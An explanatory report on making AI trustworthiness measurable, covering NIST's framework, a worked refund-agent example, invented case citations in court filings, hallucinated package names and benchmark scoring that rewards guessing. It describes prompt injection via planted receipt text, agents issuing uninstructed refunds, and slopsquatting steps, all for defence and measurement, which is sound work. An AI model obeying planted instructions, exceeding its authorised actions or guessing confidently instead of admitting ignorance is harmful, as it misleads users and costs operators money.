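# Making AI trustworthiness measurable: hallucination, prompt injection, tool predictability, auditability and failure safety, and the controls for each

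## What it takes to turn trustworthiness into tests and controls

Trustworthy AI is AI that people have good reason to rely on because its statements are accurate, attackers cannot easily subvert it, others can check what it did, and its mistakes do little harm. Governments, standards bodies and companies all use the term but list different qualities under it. Nobody can test for trustworthiness directly. A shop deciding whether to let its new AI assistant handle customers' money needs narrower tests that the assistant could fail. Engineers therefore split trustworthiness into separate properties, measure each one and add a safeguard for it.

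### Models, agents and trust

Most of these systems contain a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. On its own, a model produces only text. To let it act, developers wrap it in ordinary software called a harness, which gives it context, reads its output and enforces limits. The model can request an action, such as looking up an order number, by writing a tool call in an agreed format. The harness then runs the request in an outside program and returns the result. An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of tool calls towards a goal. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, describes nearly the same structure, with at least one generative model and "scaffolding" software that gives it tools.

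In the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) add to their definition the condition that people check on an agent far less often than it acts. This matters, they point out, because someone can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but an agent working in a financial account may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse. "Output" therefore has to mean everything the system emits, including actions.

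Trust is an attitude of the people who use a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, including the harness around the model. Users can trust a fluent, courteous assistant more than its error rate merits, or fail to trust a sound one. A customer satisfaction survey measures trust, so a company that relies on it alone can see its score rise while the answers get worse.

### NIST's seven characteristics

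A common starting point in the United States is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias kept under control. Validity and reliability form the base for the rest. The chapter sets no figure that a system must reach, because NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. A NIST draft from August 2026, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes, likewise offers organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of a single test for everyone.

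NIST warns that addressing the characteristics on its list individually will not make a system trustworthy, because improving one often weakens another and a system is only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristic. A highly secure but unfair system is still undesirable, and so is an accurate one that nobody can interpret. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, a NIST workshop on AI incidents similarly noted that a technically secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs or unintended actions.

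NIST also warns about trade-offs. For example, privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse. Analysis can reveal that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but the choice of how to resolve it depends on the values at stake. NIST asks whoever makes that choice to do so openly and justify it.

The 2023 text still appears to be the current one. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 NIST's website still carried a notice that a revision was in progress, and the agency does not seem to have released one since.

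Since President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) on 29 September 2026, federal agencies have written "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* explains that the order covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI and does not require agencies to change older documents. In a federal document from late 2026, the term therefore covers a bank's fraud-detection model as well as the most capable agent. It does not imply a mind far beyond any human one, which is what philosophers have long meant by "superintelligence".

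### Five narrower properties

Five properties cover much of what goes wrong when language models answer questions and use tools.

Hallucination is false or unsupported content that a system presents as fact. *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence* (Miller, 2024) reported that NIST prefers the word "confabulation" and made it one of twelve risk categories in its 2024 profile for generative AI. The alternative is often to abstain, either by declining to answer or by stating that the answer is not known.

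Prompt injection is text from an outside source, such as a web page or an e-mail, that the model treats as an instruction. Injection resistance is how rarely such text changes what the system does. NIST's AI centre has studied the same attack on agents under the name "hijacking", according to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*.

Tool predictability is how consistently the same request leads to the same valid tool calls and results. Researchers at Princeton use "predictability" more narrowly, for knowing when a system is likely to fail. Auditability is whether others can establish afterwards, from reliable evidence, what the system did and on whose authority. Failure safety is how limited and reversible the harm is when the system goes wrong.

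Set against NIST's list, the five leave obvious gaps.

| NIST's characteristic | Its meaning, in brief | Property that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence that the system meets its intended use and goes on doing so under given conditions | Hallucination, tool predictability |
| Safe | No danger to life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Failure safety |
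| Secure and resilient | Protection against attack; recovery or graceful decline after unexpected events | Injection resistance, failure safety |
| Accountable and transparent | Information about the system and its outputs for the people who deal with it | Auditability |
| Explainable and interpretable | An account of how the system reached a decision, and why | Auditability, in small part |
| Privacy-enhanced | Freedom from intrusion and control over one's own data | None |
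| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Equality and equity; attention to bias in data, computation and people | None |

NIST says transparency can answer what happened in a system, explainability how it made a decision, and interpretability why. Auditability deals with what happened and who authorised it, so a complete record of an agent's tool calls may not explain why it made them. The five properties also leave out fairness and privacy almost entirely, so a system could pass tests for all five and still turn down customers who write in imperfect English more often than others. They cover security only partly, since NIST is also concerned about poisoned training data and stolen models, and prompt injection tests check for neither.

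Syed and colleagues also use five dimensions, but theirs are broader: safety and robustness; alignment and human oversight; transparency and auditability; data protection and governance; and regulatory compliance. Their division suits an organisation drawing up a compliance programme, but the narrower five used here are easier to score from logs and test runs.

### From property to residual risk

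After naming a property, evaluators still need to define a failure event, a metric, a threshold and a control, in that order, and then identify the residual risk.

A failure event is something that two people reading the same log would agree happened, such as the assistant giving a refund deadline that differs from the one on the policy page. "The assistant was misleading" doesn't qualify, because they could disagree about it.

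The metric divides the number of failures by the number of opportunities for failure, and the choice of denominator can greatly change the result. Suppose 1% of factual claims are wrong. If a typical answer contains twenty claims and the errors are independent, about 18% of answers contain at least one error. Both figures are correct, but a vendor will prefer to report the 1%.

The denominator needs even more care for attacks, because the attacker chooses how often to try. An attack with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries, again assuming independence. The rate also depends on which attacks are tested. Syed and colleagues cite an early benchmark of 1,054 injection test cases, in which attacks on an agent running on GPT-4 (a model from 2023) succeeded about one time in four, and more often when the attackers reinforced the planted instruction.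 Even setting aside the model's age, the one-in-four rate is not a general measure of that agent's resistance to injection.

The threshold is the failure rate at which the operator will refuse to deploy the system or will switch it off. Operators do best to set it before they see results and to base it on the damage a failure would cause. They also need enough tests to show whether the system meets it. A system that fails once in a hundred runs on average still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 runs with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Testing on that scale soon becomes impractical for rare and damaging failures, which is the main reason for wanting controls whose effect does not depend on sampling.

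A control is a safeguard that makes the failure rarer, less severe or easier to detect. The failures that remain are the residual risk, and the only way to learn its size is to repeat the measurement with the control in place.

### Four kinds of control

Training changes the model's tendencies. Developers can train a model to abstain when it lacks evidence, or to give less weight to instructions that appear inside a document. This lowers the failure rate on the kinds of input they tested, but the old behaviour may return with unfamiliar input or in the next version of the model.

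A deterministic check is a rule in ordinary code, normally in the harness, that gives the same result for the same input whatever the model outputs. An example is "No refund may exceed the price paid." This check gives the strongest assurance of the four because it holds in every case the rule covers, provided the code is correct and the agent can't bypass it. However, it can only cover conditions that code can evaluate, such as whether one amount exceeds another, and not whether a vase really arrived broken.

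Regulators differ somewhat on how much reassurance to take from a system being rule-based. US state insurance regulators have drafted questions for examiners that would let them leave out rule-based systems altogether, on the ground that insurers' rate filings already bring enough oversight, as Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, tells its examiners to look at consequences first, because a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could be a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The OCC seems right about agents, since one that follows simple rules can behave predictably and still cause a loss.

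A statistical filter is a second trained model, or a classifier, that inspects the main model's inputs or outputs. It can judge meaning, which fixed code cannot, but it can also miss hostile messages and flag innocent ones. For example, a service might receive 10,000 messages a day, 20 of them hostile. A filter that catches 95% of the hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones would, on an average day, stop 19 attacks, miss one and raise about 100 false alarms. About five in six alarms would be false, and staff who notice this may start to ignore them.

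With human decision, a person reviews the model's proposal before it takes effect. That person can weigh circumstances that nobody thought to write into a rule, but the assurance depends on how carefully they review. Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue and automation bias (the habit of deferring to a machine) as the typical weaknesses. Under the insurance regulators' draft, as Legal 500 describes it, examiners ask whether the reviewer has real authority to reverse a decision, whether he or she is qualified to judge the tool, and whether figures such as override and escalation rates show that the review works. But if a reviewer has approved 500 proposals in a row, the proposals may all have been sound, or the reviewer may have stopped reading them. The simplest way to find out is to plant a few deliberate errors.

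### A refund assistant, worked through

A hypothetical online shop deploys an agent to answer customers' refund questions and issue refunds. The agent can read the policy page, look up orders, open receipts that customers upload, and call a payment tool. The manager specifies only that it must be trustworthy. This use probably falls in the "high" tier of Syed and colleagues' risk scale, which covers significant but recoverable harm and includes managing financial accounts. The table turns the manager's specification into five tests. The details, and the figures after the table, are illustrative.

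| Property | Failure event | Metric | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A reply states a rule or an order detail that neither the policy nor the order record supports | Unsupported claims ÷ all factual claims in sampled replies | A second model checks each claim against the source before the reply goes out (statistical filter) |
| Injection resistance | Text planted in a receipt changes a refund or reveals another customer's data | Successful attacks ÷ attacks tried, for each type of attack | Code takes the payee and maximum amount from the order record and limits lookups to the customer's own account (deterministic check) |
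| Tool predictability | Ten runs of the same request do not all produce the same valid tool calls | Requests with any deviation ÷ requests tested | Practice on worked cases (training); the harness rejects malformed calls (deterministic check) |
| Auditability | An outside reviewer cannot establish who asked for a refund, which rule applied and what the system did | Refunds that the reviewer cannot reconstruct ÷ refunds sampled | The harness writes a log that the agent cannot alter (deterministic recording) |
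| Failure safety | A fault costs more than the agreed limit, or staff cannot undo it | Drills that end this way ÷ drills run | A daily cap in code (deterministic check); staff approve refunds above $100 (human decision) |

To test for hallucination, the shop could borrow from NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems*, which presents automated tools that isolate each claim in a generated report and compare it with the passage it cites. One probe checks whether the source supports the claim, another whether the claim preserves the source's balance and degree of certainty (so that "suggests" does not become "proves"), and a third whether the evidence is sufficient for a claim that broad. A language model does the judging, so the probes have their own error rates. The probes don't check whether the source is correct, so an assistant that faithfully repeats an outdated policy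 page can pass and still mislead customers. The shop should also count unanswered questions, since an assistant could avoid unsupported claims by referring everyone to the helpdesk.

The shop might tolerate one unsupported claim in 200, but no prompt injection that sends a refund to a stranger's card. No number of tests can demonstrate a rate of zero. The deterministic check prevents these refunds because the model never supplies the payee, so planted text cannot change it. The same text might still persuade the model that a worn-out coat arrived damaged. The test must also compare each poisoned receipt with a clean copy to establish that the planted text caused the failure. If an agent issues refunds nobody asked for and no attacker is involved, the problem is scope adherence, meaning whether the agent keeps to the actions its operator authorised. NIST, NSA and CISA make the same distinction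 in their definition of an "uninstructed" action, which excludes actions that result from an injection.

The definition of tool predictability needs to include the word "valid", because otherwise an assistant that rejected every claim would get a perfect score. Testers therefore need an agreed correct call for each request, and they should rephrase some requests, as customers do.

The log has to exist before anything goes wrong. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that, according to participants in a NIST workshop, AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. Asking the model why it paid is a poor substitute for a log, because its stated reasons may not reflect the computation that produced the action. A useful entry includes the customer's request, the documents in the model's context,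 the exact tool call, the payment system's response, the model and policy versions, and the name of anyone who gave approval.

Failure safety starts from the assumption that the other four have failed. If the cap allows $2,000 a day in refunds without staff approval and a fault goes unnoticed for three days, the shop loses at most $6,000 on those refunds, whatever the model does, as long as the cap works. The cap doesn't help a customer whose valid claim the assistant refused. If the shop wants to limit that harm, it needs a sixth row in the table, with a person the customer can appeal to.

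## Invented case citations in court filings

The fullest public record of AI hallucination is in court rulings. Legal briefs cite earlier decisions, opposing lawyers have every reason to look them up, and a judge who finds that a cited decision does not exist will often say so in a written ruling. Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches legal data analysis, collects these rulings in his AI Hallucination Cases database. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Six weeks earlier, the legal software vendor Vaquill (2026) had found 2,184 cases in the database, 1,492 of them from the United States.

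### What the count covers

Each entry is one decision, however many errors it deals with. Charlotin includes a case when a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material that generative AI made up. He occasionally includes cases where someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. For example, one entry covers a Spanish lawyer who cited nineteen fictional judgments of the Constitutional Court. The lawyer blamed a database error, and the court did not think the cause mattered.

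Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He told Robert that his US coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there, so the American share of the total partly reflects how easy American rulings are to find. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) adds that a crowd-sourced list cannot be definitive. The list also omits invented citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them.

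The database's 2,334 cases also cannot be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers and litigants drafted with AI over the same period. Charlotin does not think there are many cases, all things considered. He may well be right given how much litigation there is, but the database counts only detected errors, so its total is a lower limit.

The same gap makes the recent trend hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth, and he largely credits better models and tools for the decline. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* offers some support. It describes a retest of known model quirks on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, in which the newer models almost never attributed information to nonexistent academic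 sources, though the analysis appeared in a blog post without peer review. The decline may also have other causes. Lawyers may have become more careful, judges may have stopped writing at length about a familiar problem, and rulings can take months to reach the database.

Scientific publishing is a useful comparison because researchers can count all its references, both real and invented. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations were hallucinated in 2025 alone. An audit in *The Lancet* found far fewer. It flagged 4,046 of 97.1 million references in biomedical papers, with a peak of 56.9 per 10,000 papers in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Dividing Yin's 2025 estimate by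 all 2.5 million papers gives nearly 590 per 10,000, and the true rate for that year must be higher because only some of those papers appeared in 2025.

Part of this tenfold gap probably comes from the papers, since Yin included preprints that no journal had reviewed. The *Lancet* paper's strict matching rule may explain some of the rest, because it counted a reference as fabricated only if the title was missing from all four databases searched. Two people need a careful definition of when a source doesn't exist to get the same count.

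### Fourteen of sixty cases

In February 2026, Katherine Polk Failla, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* on three filings by the lawyer Steven Feldman. Flycatcher, a toy company, had sued a group of sellers over trademarks and allegedly stolen goods. Feldman represented one of the sellers, Affable Avenue, and filed a brief in June 2025 asking the court to dismiss the suit. Another defendant's lawyer looked up the citations and found at least 13 cases that did not exist, along with eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted from them. When Failla later remarked that a quarter of his cases were hallucinations, Feldman replied that the figure was 14 out of 60.

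The lawyer said he had run some of the brief's arguments through vLex, a research platform with AI features, then used Paxton AI to check the citations, and finally put the brief "through AI to check again". He never checked the citations himself. He suggested that the automated review had introduced the errors, but Judge Failla found this explanation incoherent and accepted only that AI had hallucinated the cases. Because she did not trust his description of how he had used the tools, the ruling is poor evidence of how accurate vLex or Paxton AI is. She added that he would have broken the rules even if his account were entirely true, because lawyers must read the cases they cite.

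Feldman's next two filings contained new errors. The first quoted *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 decision that made fake ChatGPT citations notorious, but the quoted words came from a law firm's article about it. The second cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, which did not exist as cited. Judge Failla entered default judgment against Feldman's client, Affable, which lost without a ruling on the merits of its defence. She wrote that she had no objection to lawyers using AI, and based the sanction on Feldman's refusal to verify his filings or be honest about them.

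After a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a Louisiana lawyer's first draft, the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, The Straits Times reports. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them, and fined him $1,000.

A second model can spot a case name that looks odd, but unless it checks the law reports, it can only test whether a citation is plausible. Invented citations are plausible because of how they are generated. Charlotin points out that legal citations always follow the same format, which makes a convincing fake easy to generate.

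### Three tests for a citation

The errors in these briefs were of different kinds and need different checks. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that LawDistrict, a company that sells legal forms online, classed 3,609 documented errors from US cases as fabricated citations (53%), misrepresentations of real cases (26%) and false quotations (20%). LawDistrict's commercial interest means it is not an ideal source. Rough counts from Charlotin's database in Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) give nearly the same split, but the two sets of counts may rest on many of the same rulings.

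| Test | Share of errors | Control | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | 53% | Look up the identifier, then compare the name, court and date (deterministic check) | A real case cited for something it does not say |
| Does the quotation match? | 20% | Search the full text for the quoted words (deterministic check) | Accurate words taken out of context, and any paraphrase |
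| Does the source support the claim? | 26% | A model or a person compares the claim with the passage (statistical filter or human decision) | Misreadings that the checker shares or overlooks |

If the first two checks worked perfectly, they would catch 73% of the errors in LawDistrict's data. They would probably catch a smaller share of all errors in court filings, because a missing case is easy to prove but a misread one can go unnoticed. The 26% figure for misread cases is therefore likely to be too low.

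For the first test, software extracts the identifier from the brief and looks it up in a database of decisions. In American law, the identifier is usually a volume, a series and a page. Feldman's *Himmelstein* citation gave 908 F.3d 49, meaning page 49 of volume 908 of the *Federal Reporter*'s third series. That page exists, but it falls in the middle of an unrelated criminal appeal. Checking only that the page exists would not have caught the false citation, so the software must also check that the case names match.

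A search by name alone can also turn up a real case that isn't the one the lawyer meant. Feldman found a real *Himmelstein v. Comcast* under a different citation and sent the judge a screenshot as proof that his citation existed. That case concerned credit reporting and never mentioned the New York consumer law he had cited it for. The decision he had meant was against a different company, and other lawyers in the suit had already cited it correctly.

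A lookup can also flag real cases as fake, because some databases lack unpublished decisions. Occasionally the database itself is wrong. When *Varghese*, one of the fake cases from *Mata*, first became public, the two main American research platforms, Westlaw and Lexis, both added its full text and linked to the other fake cases it cited. The platforms removed the text within days, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), but anyone who searched for the case in the meantime might have concluded that it was real.

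Checking a quotation takes more work because it requires the full text of the decision and a rule for what counts as a match. Lawyers legitimately shorten quotations with ellipses and change words in brackets, and scanned opinions contain line breaks and misread letters. Software that requires an exact match will flag legitimate quotations, while software that allows too many differences may accept a quotation that omits the word "not". Once the rule is fixed, the check produces the same result every time, and it would have caught all eight misquoted cases in Feldman's first brief. It does not show whether the quoted sentence is the court's conclusion or its summary of the losing side's argument.

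The third test is whether the passage entails the claim, so that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. For example, "we assume without deciding that the law applies" does not support the claim that the court decided the law applies, although the two share most of their words. A model can be given both and asked whether the passage supports the claim, as NIST's measurement probes do for generated reports. The answer can't be looked up in a record, and two competent lawyers can disagree about how broadly a decision applies. The answer may also depend on parts of the opinion that the checker never saw, or on a later decision that overruled it.

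Measured accuracy figures are also hardest to find here. *Solving hallucinations with LOIS* describes how Filevine, a legal software company, used its own AI tool to check filings for these same three types of error. The company left the rate of missed errors for future work, because measuring it requires a set of filings in which people have already marked every mistake. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether a filing with no flagged errors is sound or the tool missed some.

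Human checkers can do well when they have time and a motive, but few readers outside a lawsuit have an opponent who is paid to find their mistakes. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a Cook County, Illinois, case in which the court found fourteen misrepresented legal propositions in one brief. The court ordered the attorney to pay $10,000 and the law firm $49,500.

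*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, considers whether courts could run some of the checks themselves. There is a strong case for starting with the lookup, because it costs little to run and its result is easy to contest. LawDistrict also found that 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves, many of whom can't afford Westlaw or Lexis. The same three tests apply to other systems, using different records. For example, an agent's claims about its own work can be checked against the log of its tool calls.

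### Giving the model real documents

All three checks come after the model has written something. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, tries to prevent the errors by supplying relevant documents before it starts. Many legal research products use some version of it, and the usual sequence is as follows:

1. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the collection of decisions into passages. A second model, the embedding model, turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
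2. When a user asks a question, the embedding model converts it in the same way. The software scores each passage by how close its numbers are to the question's, often together with an ordinary keyword search.
3. The harness puts the highest-scoring passages into the language model's context, with their citations and an instruction to answer from them.
4. The language model writes an answer and indicates which passage supports which statement.

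Giving the model retrieved passages makes invented cases much less likely, because it has real citations to copy. The harness can also run a simple, deterministic check that rejects any citation that does not belong to one of those passages.

Other errors can enter at every step. The collection may lack the right decision, or contain one that a higher court has since overruled. A passage can closely match the question but come from the wrong state, because similarity in meaning does not establish legal authority. The instruction to use only the supplied passages is just more text in the model's context, so the model may still fill gaps from its training. It can also misread a suitable passage and present a dissenting judge's view as the law. If the search finds nothing relevant, the safest response is to abstain, but that requires the model to recognise that the passages are inadequate.

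RAG therefore helps most with the first test and least with the third. A user who clicks the link will find a real decision, which is reassuring, and may not read far enough to notice that it doesn't match the claim it is cited for.

In the best-known measurement, from 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial legal research tools that used retrieval and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if its cited source did not support it, so the rates include errors other than invented cases. The results are now mainly of historical interest because today's products run on newer models.

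Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) looked at incidents in court cases up to mid-December 2025 and found that the tools named included Westlaw's and LexisNexis's AI products, along with ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude. Most rulings did not identify the tool. According to The Straits Times, Charlotin's data suggest that specialised legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots, but it is hard to say by how much without knowing how many people use each kind. Law firms that subscribe to legal tools may also have more staff to check their briefs, which could explain part of the difference.

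### When the invented name can become real

Programmers face a similar problem, because models that write code sometimes ask for packages that do not exist. Most software relies on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers install by name from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often language models invent package names by repeating a 2024 experiment on newer models. In April 2026, he gave 39,969 programming requests, about half from the question site Stack Overflow and half written by a language model, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and collected 199,840 answers. His software extracted the package names from the install commands and import statements and looked them up in the live registries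 in November. A name counted as absent only if two different lookup methods failed to find it in two rounds at least twelve hours apart. He also compared dates, so that a package created after the model had named it still counted as invented.

The five models' hallucination rates for package mentions ranged from 3.63% to 5.02%. In the 2024 experiment, commercial models averaged 5.2% and open-source models 21.7%, while the best single model reached 3.59%. Weaker models have caught up, but the best rate has hardly changed, at least among these five models, which had no search tools and are no longer the newest. Unlike invented academic references, hallucinated packages do not seem to have nearly disappeared.

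The choice of denominator changes the ranking. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mention, at 5.02%, but the lowest per answer, at 2.15%. This is mainly because it refused or returned no usable code for nearly a third of the requests. A buyer who compared the models only on the per-answer rate would have picked the one that most often failed to provide usable code.

An existence check can also flag real things as invented, as Churilov's corrections show. Earlier versions of the paper gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, which were too high because they relied on older package lists and counted some correct code as errors. In Python, the name a program imports can differ from the name of the package that provides it. For example, `import yaml` is correct although the package is called PyYAML. Removing these cases and checking the live registries lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

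A made-up package name is harmless while nobody has registered it, because the install command fails. But anyone with an email address can register a new name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. In slopsquatting, an attacker asks a model many programming questions, collects the package names it invents, and uploads malicious code under one of them. The next programmer who gets that suggestion and installs the package runs the attacker's code. The model's output is the same as before, but checking that the package exists no longer catches the error.

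All five models made up the same 104 names, so these names would reach users of several companies' products. Of the 104, 54 were one character away from the name of a registered package, so a hurried reader could easily mistake them for real packages. Churilov estimates that collecting names on the scale of his study costs about $1,160.

Few people seem to have taken the opportunity so far. After about six months, 25 of 2,282 invented names, or roughly 1%, had been registered. One of them carried a malware record. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers sometimes reserve such names to protect them. More worryingly, the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries took it down.

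The list of names invented by all the models was public for six months by mistake, which allowed a rough test of whether publication attracts attackers. One of the 104 published names was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% of each group. But the groups were small, and the study would have reliably detected only a rise from 1% to about 10% or more.

The registries can block some of the names. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its existing rules left 41 of the names on his earlier list open to registration, and on npm outsiders cannot register names in an organisation's section. A company can protect itself more fully by setting its installation software to accept only packages on a list its staff have reviewed. This check is also deterministic, but it depends on the company's approval, which an attacker cannot change by registering a name. Staff then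 have to review every addition to the list, including packages a model recommends.

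## Benchmarks that reward guessing over admitting ignorance

A model that cannot recall a real case or package could say so instead of inventing one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why models so often guess. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Three of the four authors work or used to work at OpenAI, which sells some of the models they discuss.

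In November 2025 the authors asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. Claude named an investment fund, DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and none of the three said it didn't know. The authors think this happens because learning from text makes some false statements unavoidable at first, and the tests developers then use to compare models reward guessing.

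### Why learning from text produces false statements

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from its training text how likely different pieces of text are. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but they cannot work out a person's birthday if they have never seen it, because birthdays follow no pattern.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, sorting statements into true and false. The sorting test consists half of true statements from the training text and half of plausible false ones picked at random. Any pretrained model can do the sorting: a statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of plausible false statements. They prove that:

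error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − calibration gap

The factor of two arises because false statements make up half the test. If there are 1,000 plausible false statements, each makes up 1/2,000 of the test. If the model classifies one as true, it must have given that statement a probability above 1/1,000, so it generates the statement at least twice as often as the statement appears in the test.

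The calibration gap covers the opposite mistake of giving true statements too little probability. A well-calibrated model produces low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training text. If there are few true statements to choose from, false ones make up the rest. Calibration also keeps the model from leaving birthdays out, because it has learned to state them about as often as people do.

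Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once matters because it indicates how many facts the text is missing. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by other researchers largely confirmed the relationship.

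The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. Errors in real text would cause the model to make more. The proof also assumes good calibration, which pretraining tends to produce and later training can destroy. The birthday result also requires that facts be random and independent of each other, and that the questions resemble the training examples. The authors call this last assumption unrealistic but expect even more errors without it. The theorem therefore applies to a model fresh from pretraining and does not show that a finished product has to hallucinate. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's post about the preprint, rejects the idea that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can abstain.

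The theory also explains invented references less well than invented birthdays. Published works usually appear many times in the training text, so the rule of thumb predicts few errors, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. The paper suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This explanation seems plausible, but it is separate from the theory.

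### How right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but developers also choose between versions of a model by their benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. On a question where a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.1 points on average and abstaining scores none. Over 1,000 such questions, guessing scores about 100 points and produces about 900 false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

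"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for "I don't know". WildBench's grading instructions could still score an honest "I don't know" below an answer rated fair despite factual errors.

OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

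Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison and added a condition in which they told the models to make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini at 20.2%. It had scored lower without that instruction because it often declined to answer. Its error rate also rose, from 20.8% to 76.7%, so how careful a model appears can depend on its instructions.

### A penalty that sets the required confidence

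The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence the evaluator wants a model to have before it answers. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 60%, it is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

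| Required confidence (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 10% sure | At 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.60 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

School exams have long used penalties like these. Kalai and colleagues add an "open rubric", which states the scoring in the question itself so that the model can adjust its answers to the penalty. They also want the main benchmarks to adopt it, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when many other benchmarks reward guessing.

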